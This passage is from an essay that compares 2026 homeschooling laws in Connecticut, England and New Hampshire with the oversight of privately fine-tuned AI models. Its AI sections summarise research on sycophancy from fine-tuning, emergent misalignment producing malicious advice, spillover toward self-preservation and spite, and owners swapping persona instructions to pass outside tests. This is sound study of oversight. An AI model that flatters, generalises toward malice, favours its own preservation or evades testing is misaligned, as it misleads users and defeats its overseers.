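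HSLDA has asked the US Department of Education to intervene under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which limits what schools may disclose from pupils' records without their parents' consent. HSLDA argues that a search for past abuse is not an educational function, and that Congress allowed schools to share records with child-welfare agencies only in narrow circumstances. Connecticut's legislators evidently expected this objection, because the state's Act designates the child-welfare department a "state educational authority" for the check. A state probably cannot escape a federal privacy law just by giving an agency a new title, so much will depend on whether federal officials think the check serves education.

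HSLDA overstates what the Act does to families. According to the official summary, the bar on homeschooling applies to adults who are on the registry or under investigation when the district checks, and parents can challenge the findings. HSLDA says the law "permanently bars" homeschooling where a household member is on the registry, even if the listing is later overturned. Families who are already homeschooling do not have to undergo the check, yet HSLDA says the law treats every homeschooling family in the state as a suspect.

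A better complaint is that parents cannot withdraw a child from school while an agency is investigating them. Suppose a bullied boy has missed weeks of school and someone has reported his parents for neglect because of it. Even if the agency clears them a month later, he would have to stay enrolled until then at the school that is making him miserable, because of an unproven accusation.

### England's registers, visits and consent

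England also acted after a child's death. Sara Sharif was ten when her father and stepmother murdered her in Surrey in 2023, a few months after they took her out of school to educate her at home. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament, a minister linked the new rules on home visits to the official review of her case.

English councils already have a duty to identify children who are not receiving a suitable education. The Department for Education's *Children Not In School Register IA*, an assessment of the new rules' likely effects, says councils cannot be sure they are fulfilling this duty while most parents do not have to tell them about home education. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, therefore requires every council to keep a register of children not in school. Parents will have 15 days to report that their child belongs on the register.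 They must give the child's name, date of birth and address, the names of the parents who teach the child, and an estimate of how many hours the child spends learning from them and from other people. The council must ask for updates at least once a year, but no more than once every three months.

The council can also require information from tutors and other providers who teach a child for more than a set amount of time without a parent actively involved. This may reveal children whose parents have not registered them.

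Within 15 days of registering a child, the council must consider where she lives, and it may ask to visit her inside the home. Parents can refuse, but the council must take the refusal into account when it decides whether to start the process that can end in compulsory school attendance. The UK government's *CWSA Policy Summary Notes* say that a council that cannot see the home may conclude that it lacks evidence of a suitable education. Ministers have said that a refusal alone will not decide the matter.

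Most parents will still be able to withdraw a child from school without permission. Parents will need the council's consent in three situations:

- The council arranged the child's place at a special school.
- The council is investigating whether she is at risk of significant harm.
- She is on a child protection plan, or has been on one in the past five years.

The council must refuse consent if it thinks that attending school would be in the child's best interests, or that her parents have not made suitable arrangements to educate her. Otherwise it must give consent. Parents can appeal to the Secretary of State, but a council that has refused does not have to consider a new application for six months.

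This is the Act's greatest departure from the old law. A council can refuse to let a parent withdraw a child from a special school because it thinks school would be better, even if the parent has arranged an excellent education at home. The government's reason for covering children with protection plans is that school gives other adults a chance to notice if someone is harming them. That reason does not obviously apply to a disabled child whose parents nobody suspects of harm. Some families will want to leave a special school because it has failed their child.

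Opponents are raising money for a judicial review of whether these powers are lawful. Fiona Nicholson, a home-education advocate, says in *Best Interests*, on her website Ed Yourself, that the fundraising appeal had raised around £66,000 from nearly 3,000 pledges. She objects that council officers, not courts, will decide what is best for the child. She also thinks officers will be afraid to let a child leave school, because the council may be blamed if something then goes wrong. This is plausible, since wrongly letting a child leave is more likely to make the news than wrongly keeping one in school.

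If a council thinks that a child is not receiving a suitable education, it must give her parents notice and at least 15 days to show that she is. It may also serve a notice if parents withhold information for the register or give incorrect information. Parents who fail to satisfy the council can receive a school attendance order, which names a school where they must enrol the child. Disobeying the order is a crime, punishable by a fine or imprisonment, though the government expects courts to imprison parents only in the most severe cases. A convicted parent who keeps disobeying can be prosecuted again under the same order.

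Once the council has served notice, the parents bear the burden of proof, much as Reich wanted. Gloucestershire County Council's *FAQs relating to the Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) tells families that attendance orders are a last resort. But under the Act, the council must serve the order if the parents have not satisfied it and it considers it expedient that the child should attend school.

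In return, the Act requires councils to give advice and information to registered families who ask for it. This may include how to enter a child for GCSEs, the exams English pupils usually take at sixteen. Councils must also offer home-educating parents a forum twice a year to discuss how the system is working.

Parliament chose to try out compulsory meetings between families and officials before a child leaves school, perhaps because it could not agree to require them of every family. In a pilot lasting between two and five years, parents in up to 30 percent of English councils will have to attend a meeting about their plans, normally with the child. The council cannot use the meeting to refuse. If the parents still want to home educate afterwards, and do not need consent on other grounds, the school must remove the child's name from its roll.

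None of these duties binds parents yet. A few provisions took effect immediately for limited purposes, but the rest require detailed regulations first, and Ed Yourself's *Guidance Consultation England 2026* notes that the government has set no starting date.

### What counts as a "suitable" education in England?

Parents in England already have to make sure their child receives an efficient, full-time education suitable to her age, ability and aptitude and to any special educational needs. The Act does not redefine "suitable", add required subjects or introduce a test, so the government can present the measures as helping councils with existing duties rather than changing what parents owe their children.

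The existing standard is vague, but the courts have partly defined it. In the *Talmud Torah* case of 1985, which concerned a strictly Orthodox Jewish school, an English judge held that an education that mainly prepares a child for life in her own community can be suitable, as long as it does not prevent her from choosing another way of life later. Under the Department for Education's 2019 guidance on home education, which is still in use, children should similarly be able to live outside the community they grew up in if they later want to.

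English law has therefore long contained a modest version of Feinberg's right to an open future. It lets parents raise a child within one faith, as Galston and Burtt would, provided she could later leave it. Like Feinberg's principle, it is vague about how open her future must be.

The definition stays the same, but councils will apply it differently. Before ordering a child to attend school, a council must consider where she lives and learns, how her parents are educating her and, where relevant, what she is learning. Under the policy notes, officers should record problems such as overcrowding or excessive noise. Smith and Morgan (2025), then the ministers steering the bill, accepted in *Letter to Lord Wei* that the measures would mean "a change in practice" for home-educating families. A parent whose teaching satisfied the council last year could find it harder to do so under the new process.

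Much may depend on the guidance that councils will have to follow. The Department for Education published a draft for consultation on 12 November 2026, together with proposals for the regulations. According to Ed Yourself, the draft is 126 pages long and deals with several practical disputes from the Act's passage through Parliament, including home visits, the pilot meetings and what to tell separated parents who are in conflict. Parents would have to report an outside provider who teaches the child for six hours a week. None of the new points Ed Yourself picks out is about the subjects or values that parents teach. That is weak evidence of how the draft would affect a devout family, and the worked examples near its end may influence council officers more than any general statement.

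An earlier draft from 2023, which the government has since replaced with the new one, gives some idea of what officials look for. It told councils to check that children were suitably "literate in English and numerate", as Whittaker reported in *Councils urged to create ‘voluntary’ home education registers*. This standard is close to the basic skills that Kunzman would test, and a council could assess it without examining a family's beliefs.

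Ministers do expect councils to look at beliefs in one situation. In *Minister Smith to Lord Harris of Haringey CWSB*, Jacqui Smith wrote that councils assessing home education should consider whether a child is at risk of radicalisation. She also wrote that failing to provide a suitable education can meet the legal threshold for "significant harm", which allows a court to place a child under a council's supervision or in its care. A dispute about a child's education can therefore become a child-protection case.

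That possibility worries parents whose children cannot cope with school. In Special Needs Jungle's *Can't attend ≠ won't educate* (2026), Cathy Wassall of the Autistic Girls Network objects that the new draft blames parents for "educational neglect" if the council decides home education is unsuitable. An autistic girl who has spent a year too anxious to leave her bedroom may have little schoolwork to show an officer, even though her mother may have been right to let her recover first.

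The Home Education Futures Group's *Our Shared Interest* (2026) proposes a different way of judging suitability. The group, which includes members of the House of Lords, council representatives, teachers and home educators, wants a consistent national approach under which any teaching method can qualify, so that the judgment does not depend on a local officer's opinion or on how schools do things. Councils would concentrate on finding children who are not receiving a suitable education. Nicholson (2026), in *Home Education Futures Report*, describes this as preventing the worst cases instead of assessing every family. Council staff told the group that home education had grown massively without a matching increase in staff.

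This is close to Glanzer's view that the state should look for failure instead of asking every parent to prove success, but the group reaches it mainly for practical reasons. An officer responsible for hundreds of children can't judge each education carefully, and a hurried judgement will probably favour families whose work looks like school. Even if it accepts every teaching method, the proposal still needs some minimum result. A capable fourteen-year-old should be able to read, and somebody has to check whether she can.

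Some of the group's other recommendations would cost councils money but make parents less reluctant to deal with them. It wants every home-educated child to be able to sit exams locally, paid for partly with what the government saves by not funding a school place. It also wants a national code of conduct for home-education officers and more "flexi-schooling", in which children attend school part-time. The group says this could help children with special needs or past trauma, and perhaps lead some back to school. Flexi-schooling would also suit a state that wanted sheltered children to meet other people, although the group does not recommend it for that reason.

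### New Hampshire's repeal and other American bills

New Hampshire, by contrast, loosened its rules. In *Good legislation passes in 2026*, an article for HSLDA, Dentel (2026) reports that Governor Kelly Ayotte signed House Bill 1268 in mid-July. Parents previously had to notify the authorities once, and again if they moved to a new district. They also had to teach certain subjects and have the child assessed each year. The new law removed all three duties and states that "home education shall be an alternative to compulsory attendance at a public school".

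Ralph Rodriguez, an HSLDA lawyer, thinks this sentence will protect families from unfounded accusations of truancy or educational neglect. It should help a parent whose child is at home on a school day, since absence from school no longer suggests that anything is wrong. But it also leaves investigators with less information. Under the old law, a missing notice or assessment might have led officials to ask about the child. Now they must usually wait until someone notices a problem and reports it.

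The repeal gives New Hampshire something like the system Glanzer prefers, but without notices or assessments, researchers will have trouble learning whether that system works.

Tennessee made a smaller change. Families who homeschool under one of its legal options must still test their children in certain grades, but a law signed in May lets them use any nationally normed achievement test. It also removes penalties that could have sent a child back to public school for doing poorly on the tests. A dyslexic boy whose mother teaches him well could therefore fail the tests repeatedly and still be homeschooled.

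Idaho's new law generally treats homeschool diplomas as equal to public school ones for people seeking licences in at least ten kinds of work. Before it passed, a young woman wanted to become an estate agent, but the licensing body questioned her homeschool diploma. The law spares graduates this unfair obstacle, but it also leaves parents to decide what the diploma certifies.

Dentel complains that lawmakers in several states wanted more oversight in 2026. The New Jersey bill would tie parents' teaching to the state's learning standards, regulating the content of education much more than Connecticut's law does. Such standards usually cover history and health as well as arithmetic, so a family could have to teach material it rejects. If the bill passed, courts would probably have to consider how far *Mahmoud* protects a religious parent who must do the teaching herself.

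### Seeing the child without judging her beliefs

The laws in Connecticut and England mostly concern whether anyone knows where a child is and whether she is safe. The English government describes school as a "key line of sight" to children at risk. *Safeguarding children who are not in school*, a guide for professionals published by the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel in September 2026, warns that children out of school may become less visible to services. It tells councils to offer vulnerable children safe opportunities to talk in private, which a child who is frightened of her parents needs far more than an approved curriculum. It also tells police and health workers to ask about a child's education when they meet her.

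Officials who see a child can still learn what her family believes. Regulations may require English registers to include a child's "protected characteristics", which in law include religion, if the council has that information or can reasonably obtain it, though parents would not have to supply it. Recording religion could help a council notice that it was visiting families of one faith more than others, but it could also make such visits easier to arrange. Parents who know why nineteenth-century reformers built common schools may wonder who will be able to read the register.

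The laws of 2026 would change little about most children's lessons, as the case of the devout twelve-year-old shows. If she lived in Connecticut, her parents would probably not have to file the annual form, and they could still teach her about other religions only as errors. In New Hampshire, the authorities would require no notice, subjects or assessments from them. In England, her parents would have to register her, and an officer might ask to visit. An officer who did visit would find a secure, well-read girl in a quiet home and would probably be satisfied.

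He could be less satisfied only if he took the 1985 ruling seriously and asked whether her education had closed off other ways of life. The Act allows him to ask for a visit and requires him to consider what she is learning, but it gives him no better way to answer that question than English officials had before.

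## What happens to an AI model's values when it is fitted to one owner?

English officials can at least ask to visit a homeschooled child, but probably no official will ask to inspect an AI model that someone retrains on a home computer. Even the model's owner may not know everything the retraining changed.

Researchers use the term "values" for patterns in what a model writes, such as how often its advice favours loyalty over ambition. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) note in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that AI systems do not hold beliefs as people do, but that their language still expresses values and can affect readers. Developers normally train one set of values into a model and give everyone the same version.

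Personalised alignment adjusts the model to one person instead. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating the probability of each possible next word, given the words so far. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines a personalised model as one whose estimates also depend on who the user is. Two people who ask whether to leave a steady job could then get different advice, one cautious and one bold.

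### Three ways to fit a model to one person

The simplest way to fit a model to one owner is to add text. The user writes instructions, such as "be blunt" or "I am a Quaker", and the product may also store a summary of earlier conversations as memory. The software puts this text in front of each new question. The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets to determine its answers, stay the same. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), commercial products mostly personalise this way.

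A value profile is more systematic because it scores how much a person cares about each value on a fixed list, usually based on a questionnaire. For each question, the system identifies the relevant values and steers the answer towards the ones that matter most to that person.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. After training on examples of the answers the owner wants, the model gives similar answers without being instructed to, and nothing in the conversation explains why.

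| Method | Who can see the change | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory | The user, and the company that runs the model | The company |
| Value profile | Whoever holds the profile | Whoever runs the system |
| Fine-tuning through a company's service | The owner and the company | The company |
| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | The owner | In practice, only the owner |

Open-weight models make the last row possible. In 2026, researchers worked with several, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1. One version of Qwen3.5, with about 9 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a good home computer.

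A private copy is further from any shared standard than the other cases, partly because the developer cannot correct or withdraw it and no company can read the owner's instructions or refuse training examples. A person who modifies a model may have legal duties, but an authority would have to find out about the copy before it could enforce them. If a popular chatbot starts giving contemptuous answers about some religion, thousands of people may complain, but the only user of a private model may have wanted those answers.

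### How closely can a model follow one person's values?

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested 152 value profiles, chosen to differ as much as possible. They selected these from the profiles of 959 Americans, each scored on 19 values using a standard 57-item questionnaire. They also generated 1,501 situations in which two values conflict, each ending in a request for advice.

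For each question, the system multiplies a person's score for each value by how relevant that value is (0, 0.5 or 1), and picks the two values with the highest results. Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a promotion that would take her away from her ill father. The invented scores below show how far each value lies above or below her average.

| Value | Her score | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
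| Tradition | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Caring for those close to her | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Security | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The system prompts the model to emphasise achievement and caring and to play down security. Tradition is her highest value, but it has no effect because the classifier labelled it irrelevant to this question.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared how a person ranked the relevant values with how strongly the advice expressed them. In the next table, a match of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means there was no relationship. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and other AI models did the scoring.

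| What the researchers gave the model | Match with the person's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| The two most relevant values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| The two most relevant values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Information about a person's age, politics and ethnicity barely helped an AI model match their values. Fine-tuning helped most but made the reasoning somewhat worse. Human readers marked the fine-tuned answers down much less than the automatic judge did.

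The match was weakest for people who put power, status, achievement or wealth first, and strongest for those who care most about others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that developers' training makes models cautious and considerate by default, which makes opposing values harder to bring out. If so, some of the shared standard survives personalisation, but models fit some owners better than others.

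People noticed less difference than these correlations suggest. In a separate check, 51 readers rated on a six-point scale how strongly answers expressed the two chosen values. The average rose from 4.44 to 4.62 when the model had been told which values to favour. The readers did not see answers from fine-tuned models. A good match with the owner's values also doesn't guarantee good advice, because a man who prizes power may know this about himself and want a counsellor who restrains him.

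### Do people prefer a model fitted to them?

The PRISM-X experiment tested personalized models with the people they were personalized for. In 2023, 1,500 people rated answers from various models and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to talk with four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was a Llama model given a description of the person. The researchers had fine-tuned a third on everyone's ratings together, and a fourth on the same ratings with a short learned code for each individual.

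After seeing one answer from each model, people chose the individually tuned model 31.8 percent of the time, the one tuned on everybody 28.5 percent, the ordinary model 22.0 percent and the one with a personal description 17.7 percent. On a 100-point scale, the individually tuned model scored about 5.8 points above the ordinary one but only about 1.5 points above the one tuned on everybody, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. The poor result for personal descriptions may not apply to the best commercial products, because the experiment used fairly small models. The answers from the model with a personal description were also shorter, and people tended to rate shorter answers lower.

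Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree, and more inclined to act like a friend. These traits rose by 0.5 and 0.6 points on ten-point scales. People preferred answers with either trait, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. Someone who tries to teach a model their values by rating its answers may therefore teach it to please them instead.

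*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, looked for effects on the users themselves. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in, and a control group's had no information about the user.

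People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, equally in all three groups. Personalisation did not make them accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or regret more of what they had told it. However, people whose chatbot had a memory seem to have revealed more about themselves as the week went on, without reporting more intimate conversations. After the study, people in the questionnaire group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the control group.

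Both personalised groups were also less willing to take the chatbot's advice on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. That can't explain the memory group's result, since there was nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the different instructions they gave the personalised chatbots may be responsible.

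These mostly null results are reassuring about a week of ordinary personalisation by a company. The study was designed to detect moderately small effects, so it could have missed smaller ones, and five days is too short to show whether someone's views narrow over several years. The study also did not involve fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about a model that an owner has retrained.

### When narrow training spreads

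In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one bad habit could change its behavior broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers now call this effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and reproduces it.

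Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they associate with "toxic" characters in its original training text. They could increase or reduce the misconduct by strengthening or weakening this pattern. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the damage from the insecure code.

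Later work makes the effect look less mysterious and less uniform. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's internal representation of each question with its representation of the training examples. The more similar they were, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and the "evilness" of the answer. Rewriting the training content in a different format, such as computer code instead of advice, roughly halved the effect on average. Li and colleagues conclude that, contrary to some explanations, the model has not simply switched to an evil character.

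*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect fragile. Bad conduct at first seemed to disappear after very few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reported a small test in which half the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models showed significant misconduct outside the subject of its training.

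Narrow training still carries a risk of wider harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well while clearly avoiding the wider harm. They also trained models on chemistry answers from a public website. The answers that readers had voted down did more damage, but even the most popular ones caused some. Li and colleagues mention an earlier finding that training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can have the same effect. This finding matters more for private owners, who are unlikely to train a model on insecure code but might well include a few odd tastes of their own among the examples.

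### Can an owner change only one value?

On present evidence, changing one of a model's traits probably changes others too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including honesty, cooperation, spitefulness and a tendency to seek power. They strengthened one trait at a time in three open-weight models, using instructions, examples or one of two kinds of training, and measured the effect on the rest. On average, each of the other traits shifted by about a quarter as much as the intended one. Across all 23, the unintended shifts added up to roughly six times the intended shift, although many of the traits overlap.

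Some of the side effects are easy to understand. Arora and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 15 values, one value at a time. Training for creativity also produced more talk of innovation, and training for justice produced more talk of fairness. An owner would be unlikely to object, since it is difficult to favour justice without favouring fairness. Values can also conflict, as they can in people, so a model that puts more weight on ambition may have to put less on something else.

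Other side effects would surprise most owners. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to reason from moral duties made its answers favour its own preservation, and fine-tuning it to reason from good character made them more spiteful. Someone who wanted a model to share the ethics of their faith might train it in either way. *Value Entanglement* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that some models' judgements about grammar and economic value depended too much on whether the content was morally good, perhaps because people use "good" for all three. If a model represents different kinds of value in similar ways, training that changes one may change the others, though this explanation still needs testing.

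Some of the change comes from retraining itself, whatever value the owner chose. Hunter and colleagues also trained models on data meant to teach no particular trait, and the models' traits still changed. The small Qwen3.5 model tended to become more like its version from before its developer trained it to be an assistant, and its answers showed less care for the user. Retraining can therefore weaken a model's safeguards even when the owner does not want to remove them.

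Neither owners nor anyone else can predict the side effects very well yet. When Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a description of the experiment, its forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.35. The effects of the same training on other models were a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.71. The team ran each training condition only once, so some individual effects may be due to chance, but the general pattern appeared in all three models.

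Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem either. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but the models' answers became more empathetic and validating whichever value the researchers trained. An owner who trained a model to be more honest could therefore also make it more likely to tell them they are right, and might take its agreement as a sign that the training had worked.

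Better tools may reduce these effects. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model's internal representations of different values overlap, and correcting for that overlap when steering the model towards several values at once. This could help a careful owner, but only with values someone has thought to measure.

### Personalisation within bounds

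Kirk and colleagues made the best-known proposal for limiting personalisation in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), before any of these experiments, and developed the argument in their 2024 article. They first object to giving everyone the same model. Hundreds of millions of people with conflicting beliefs use these systems, yet the systems' values have typically reflected feedback from fewer than 100 paid raters, who follow guidelines written by a few developers. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

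Personalisation could accommodate more people's values and give users more control. It could also make them dependent, lead to intrusive profiling and confirm their prejudices. If enough people used models that agreed with them, society might become more divided. The benefits and risks often have the same source, because a model that understands someone well is both more useful to them and easier to rely on too much.

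Kirk and colleagues' 2023 proposal has three tiers. States or international bodies would set the outermost limits, and the organisation that provides a model could add its own restrictions and requirements. Users could then fit the model to themselves within those bounds. This resembles the way many countries treat schools with different values. Kirk and colleagues present where the limits should lie, and who should decide this, as open questions.

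Researchers have since done more to test the risks on their list than to fill in the tiers. The DeepMind study found little sign, over five days, that personalisation itself increases attachment or over-reliance. PRISM-X found a rise in sycophancy, which gives more support to the worry that models will tell people what they want to hear. But it measured both fine-tuned models together, so it does not show whether fitting a model to one individual adds to the problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want people to give informed consent before anyone uses their value profile, and to be able to withdraw that consent. They also want users to know when a system has tailored content to their values, because advice that fits a person's values is probably more persuasive, even when it is meant to manipulate them.

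The tiers do not solve the problem raised by the evidence on side effects. Suppose the rules let an owner choose how religious a model's advice should be, but forbid a model that encourages contempt for other people. Fine-tuning the model to give advice as religious as the owner wants might also make it encourage contempt, even though the owner never asked for that. A list of permitted changes would not prevent this, so somebody would have to test the finished model.

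Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning. A company can do this for the models it runs, which is largely what the middle tier is for. A model downloaded to a private machine has no middle tier, so only its owner can test it, and an owner who likes its answers has little reason to do so.

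## Which arguments about homeschooling apply to private AI models?

An owner who judges a retrained model by whether he likes its answers is much like a parent who sets and marks her own child's exams. But writers on homeschooling and writers on personalised AI rarely discuss each other's subject. Nobody seems to have applied each argument about regulating homeschooling to retrained models, so this comparison draws on two separate literatures.

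Rob Reich comes closest to connecting homeschooling and AI, because he has worked on both. His academic CV (Reich, 2026) lists his homeschooling papers and a year as senior advisor to the US AI Safety Institute, but no book or article whose title connects the two subjects.

### Who is in the child's position?

Reich's argument about homeschooling depends on the child having interests separate from her parents'. Suppose a man of forty fine-tunes a model to share his politics, and nobody else uses it. No child is involved, even if the retraining looks a little like an upbringing. Unless AI models have interests of their own, which is a separate dispute, the only person whose future options might narrow is the man who chose to do this.

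Liberal states normally leave such choices to adults. A man may read one newspaper all his life or enter a monastery, and by Reich's definition he can still be autonomous if nobody forced him and he could reconsider. Someone who uses a private AI model can also reconsider easily, since he can open a different chatbot in a few seconds.

He may not want to. Unlike a newspaper that shares his politics, a chatbot can tell him that he was right about the quarrel with his sister. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering advice from an AI model made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. This harm falls partly on his sister. But friends flatter too, and few people would want the state to regulate friendship for that reason.

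The adult's case changes if he did not knowingly choose the model's values. Some products build a profile of the user from earlier conversations and turn it into instructions, which software may then refine automatically. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) points out that no person wrote the model's default position in such cases, and that the user it is supposed to represent may be unable to inspect it. The argument from autonomy therefore supports an adult's right to see such a profile and switch it off, but it gives little support to limits on which values an adult may choose.

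Almost all of Reich's argument applies again when a parent gives the model to a child. The child did not choose the model's values and may be too young to know that other models would answer differently.

Parents can have good reasons for wanting such a model. In *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), Saudi parents and teachers worried that chatbots would contradict a family's religious guidance, or answer existential questions before a child had a firm grounding in her faith. Parents said that when children asked whether it was fine to lie to their parents or steal money, the chatbot usually responded agreeably. Most parents, religious or not, would object to a tutor who answered that way, though these are recollections and don't establish how often chatbots do.

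Ordinary chatbots aren't neutral either. When Bućan and colleagues gave seven commercial models a political questionnaire without special instructions, all seven scored on the progressive side of the social scale. Ebels-Duggan's doubts about neutral schools seem to apply here, as does the condition she attaches. Parents may want a tutor that presents their faith as true, but a tutor that misreports what other people believe is much harder to defend.

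### A model does not vote, but an owner can copy it

Gutmann and Macedo want children to become citizens who can deliberate and tolerate their opponents. A model does not vote or serve on a jury, so if one person's private model gives answers contemptuous of democracy, the civic damage depends largely on what that person does with them.

Copying makes a model more dangerous than this suggests. A mother who teaches her daughter for twelve years educates one citizen, who may later disagree with her, whereas an owner can retrain a model in a weekend and put it online. Within a month, thousands of strangers may be running identical copies. Owners can also connect a model to other software and have it post messages or answer strangers all night.

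It is less clear that fitting a model to individuals makes it much more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring arguments to a person's demographic group or existing opinion had only a small effect. The model's size, its later training and the rhetorical strategies in its instructions mattered more. But Akbulut and colleagues also cite Matz and colleagues, who found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones.

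*A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a speculative scenario posted on an online forum, imagines AI agents competing for converts. In the scenario, people who already trust a partisan model rarely change their minds, so the money goes into winning over the undecided. Churches and political parties have long competed in a similar way, and the scenario is not evidence that models will succeed where those institutions failed. But it does show that a private choice becomes a public matter when the owner directs the model at other people.

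The civic argument therefore applies mainly to models that people distribute or use to address the public. It applies to private use only when a model talks to a child who will later vote. In that case it adds nothing to the ordinary argument about homeschooling, because the state's interest is in what the child learns, whether from a person or a machine.

### The home and the home computer

Reich's worry that officials could get evidence only by intrusive means applies even more to a private model, because the computer that stores it may also hold the owner's letters, medical records and conversations with the model. An official who searched that computer would learn far more about the owner than an hour-long home visit would reveal about a family.

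But the state also has less reason to check on private models than on homeschooled children. Doctors, relatives and neighbours may know about a homeschooled child even if her parents don't register her, and she cannot get back a year of missed education. A retrained model may be one of twenty that a hobbyist made in a month and then deleted. Requiring a report on every altered file would be almost impossible to enforce, and harder to justify than requiring reports from every parent, which Glanzer thought absurd.

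Once an official has the model, testing it is far easier than testing a child. The model doesn't get tired, miss other lessons or feel anxious, and a computer can ask it thousands of questions overnight, far more than anyone could ask a nine-year-old. Suppose it gives a contemptuous answer to one in every thousand questions about religion. A test of 100 questions would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, while a test of 5,000 would miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

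However, the owner can change the model after the test. Bućan and colleagues show how much a one-paragraph persona can change a model's answers. They had the seven models answer 70 political questions under 12 personas and once without a persona, and repeated this ten times, for a total of 63,700 responses. The persona accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in economic answers and 93 percent in social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent of either. On a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), a hardline authoritarian persona moved the average from about 56 to about 6.

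The personas were meant to span the political spectrum, so the design partly ensured a large effect, and making the models choose from fixed answers may have exaggerated it. Even so, an official who tests a model without its owner's instructions may learn very little about the model the owner uses. The owner can delete those instructions before the test and restore them afterwards. Parents can coach a child for an examination too, but a child who reads well in the examination can still read afterwards.

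### Registration, content, tests and approval

The main tools for overseeing homeschooling all have counterparts for AI models, though most of them work worse.

| Tool | Counterpart for a private model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner reports each retrained model. | Anyone can make or delete a copy in minutes. |
| Required content | The model must answer certain questions accurately. | The owner can override this with new instructions or training. |
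| Testing | An outsider puts standard questions to the model. | The owner may use a different version from the one tested. |
| Approval | The owner needs permission to retrain or share the model. | Nobody can enforce a refusal once the owner has the file. |

Registration may be the least practical of these tools for private models. It makes more sense for models that owners share, because a website that hosts thousands of them already lists them and can attach a name to each.

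Required content is more promising than it first looks, because personalisation need not affect every answer. The system that Poole and Jahanbakhsh built first checks whether a question involves values, and does not personalise its answers to purely factual requests. A standard for children's AI tutors could make the same distinction. A tutor could advise a girl on friendship according to her family's religion and still tell her correctly how a bill becomes law. Many questions fall between the two, such as how old the Earth is, which one family regards as science and another as doctrine.

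Approval works best before anyone releases a model. Reich and three colleagues proposed a review board for such a process, to consider requests from researchers who want access to large AI models, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022). A researcher would describe the project, the kind of access it needs and how to manage the risks. At least three reviewers, including the model's developer, would assess the proposal, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer would make the final decision, but any departure from the board's advice would be public.

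The proposal covered only research access, so it doesn't show what Reich would say about people who retrain models at home. As with homeschooling, he left the details to a democratic process. He and his colleagues wrote that how the community should decide about release matters more than which policy is best.

Liang and colleagues also point out that a developer can monitor people who use a model through its own service and withdraw their access. A state can order a homeschooled child back to school, as England's councils may, but a developer can't recall a model file that many people have already copied.

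### What the law asks of people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act has rules that apply directly to people who modify models. For general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, the Act places the main duties on the "provider", who must, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training data.

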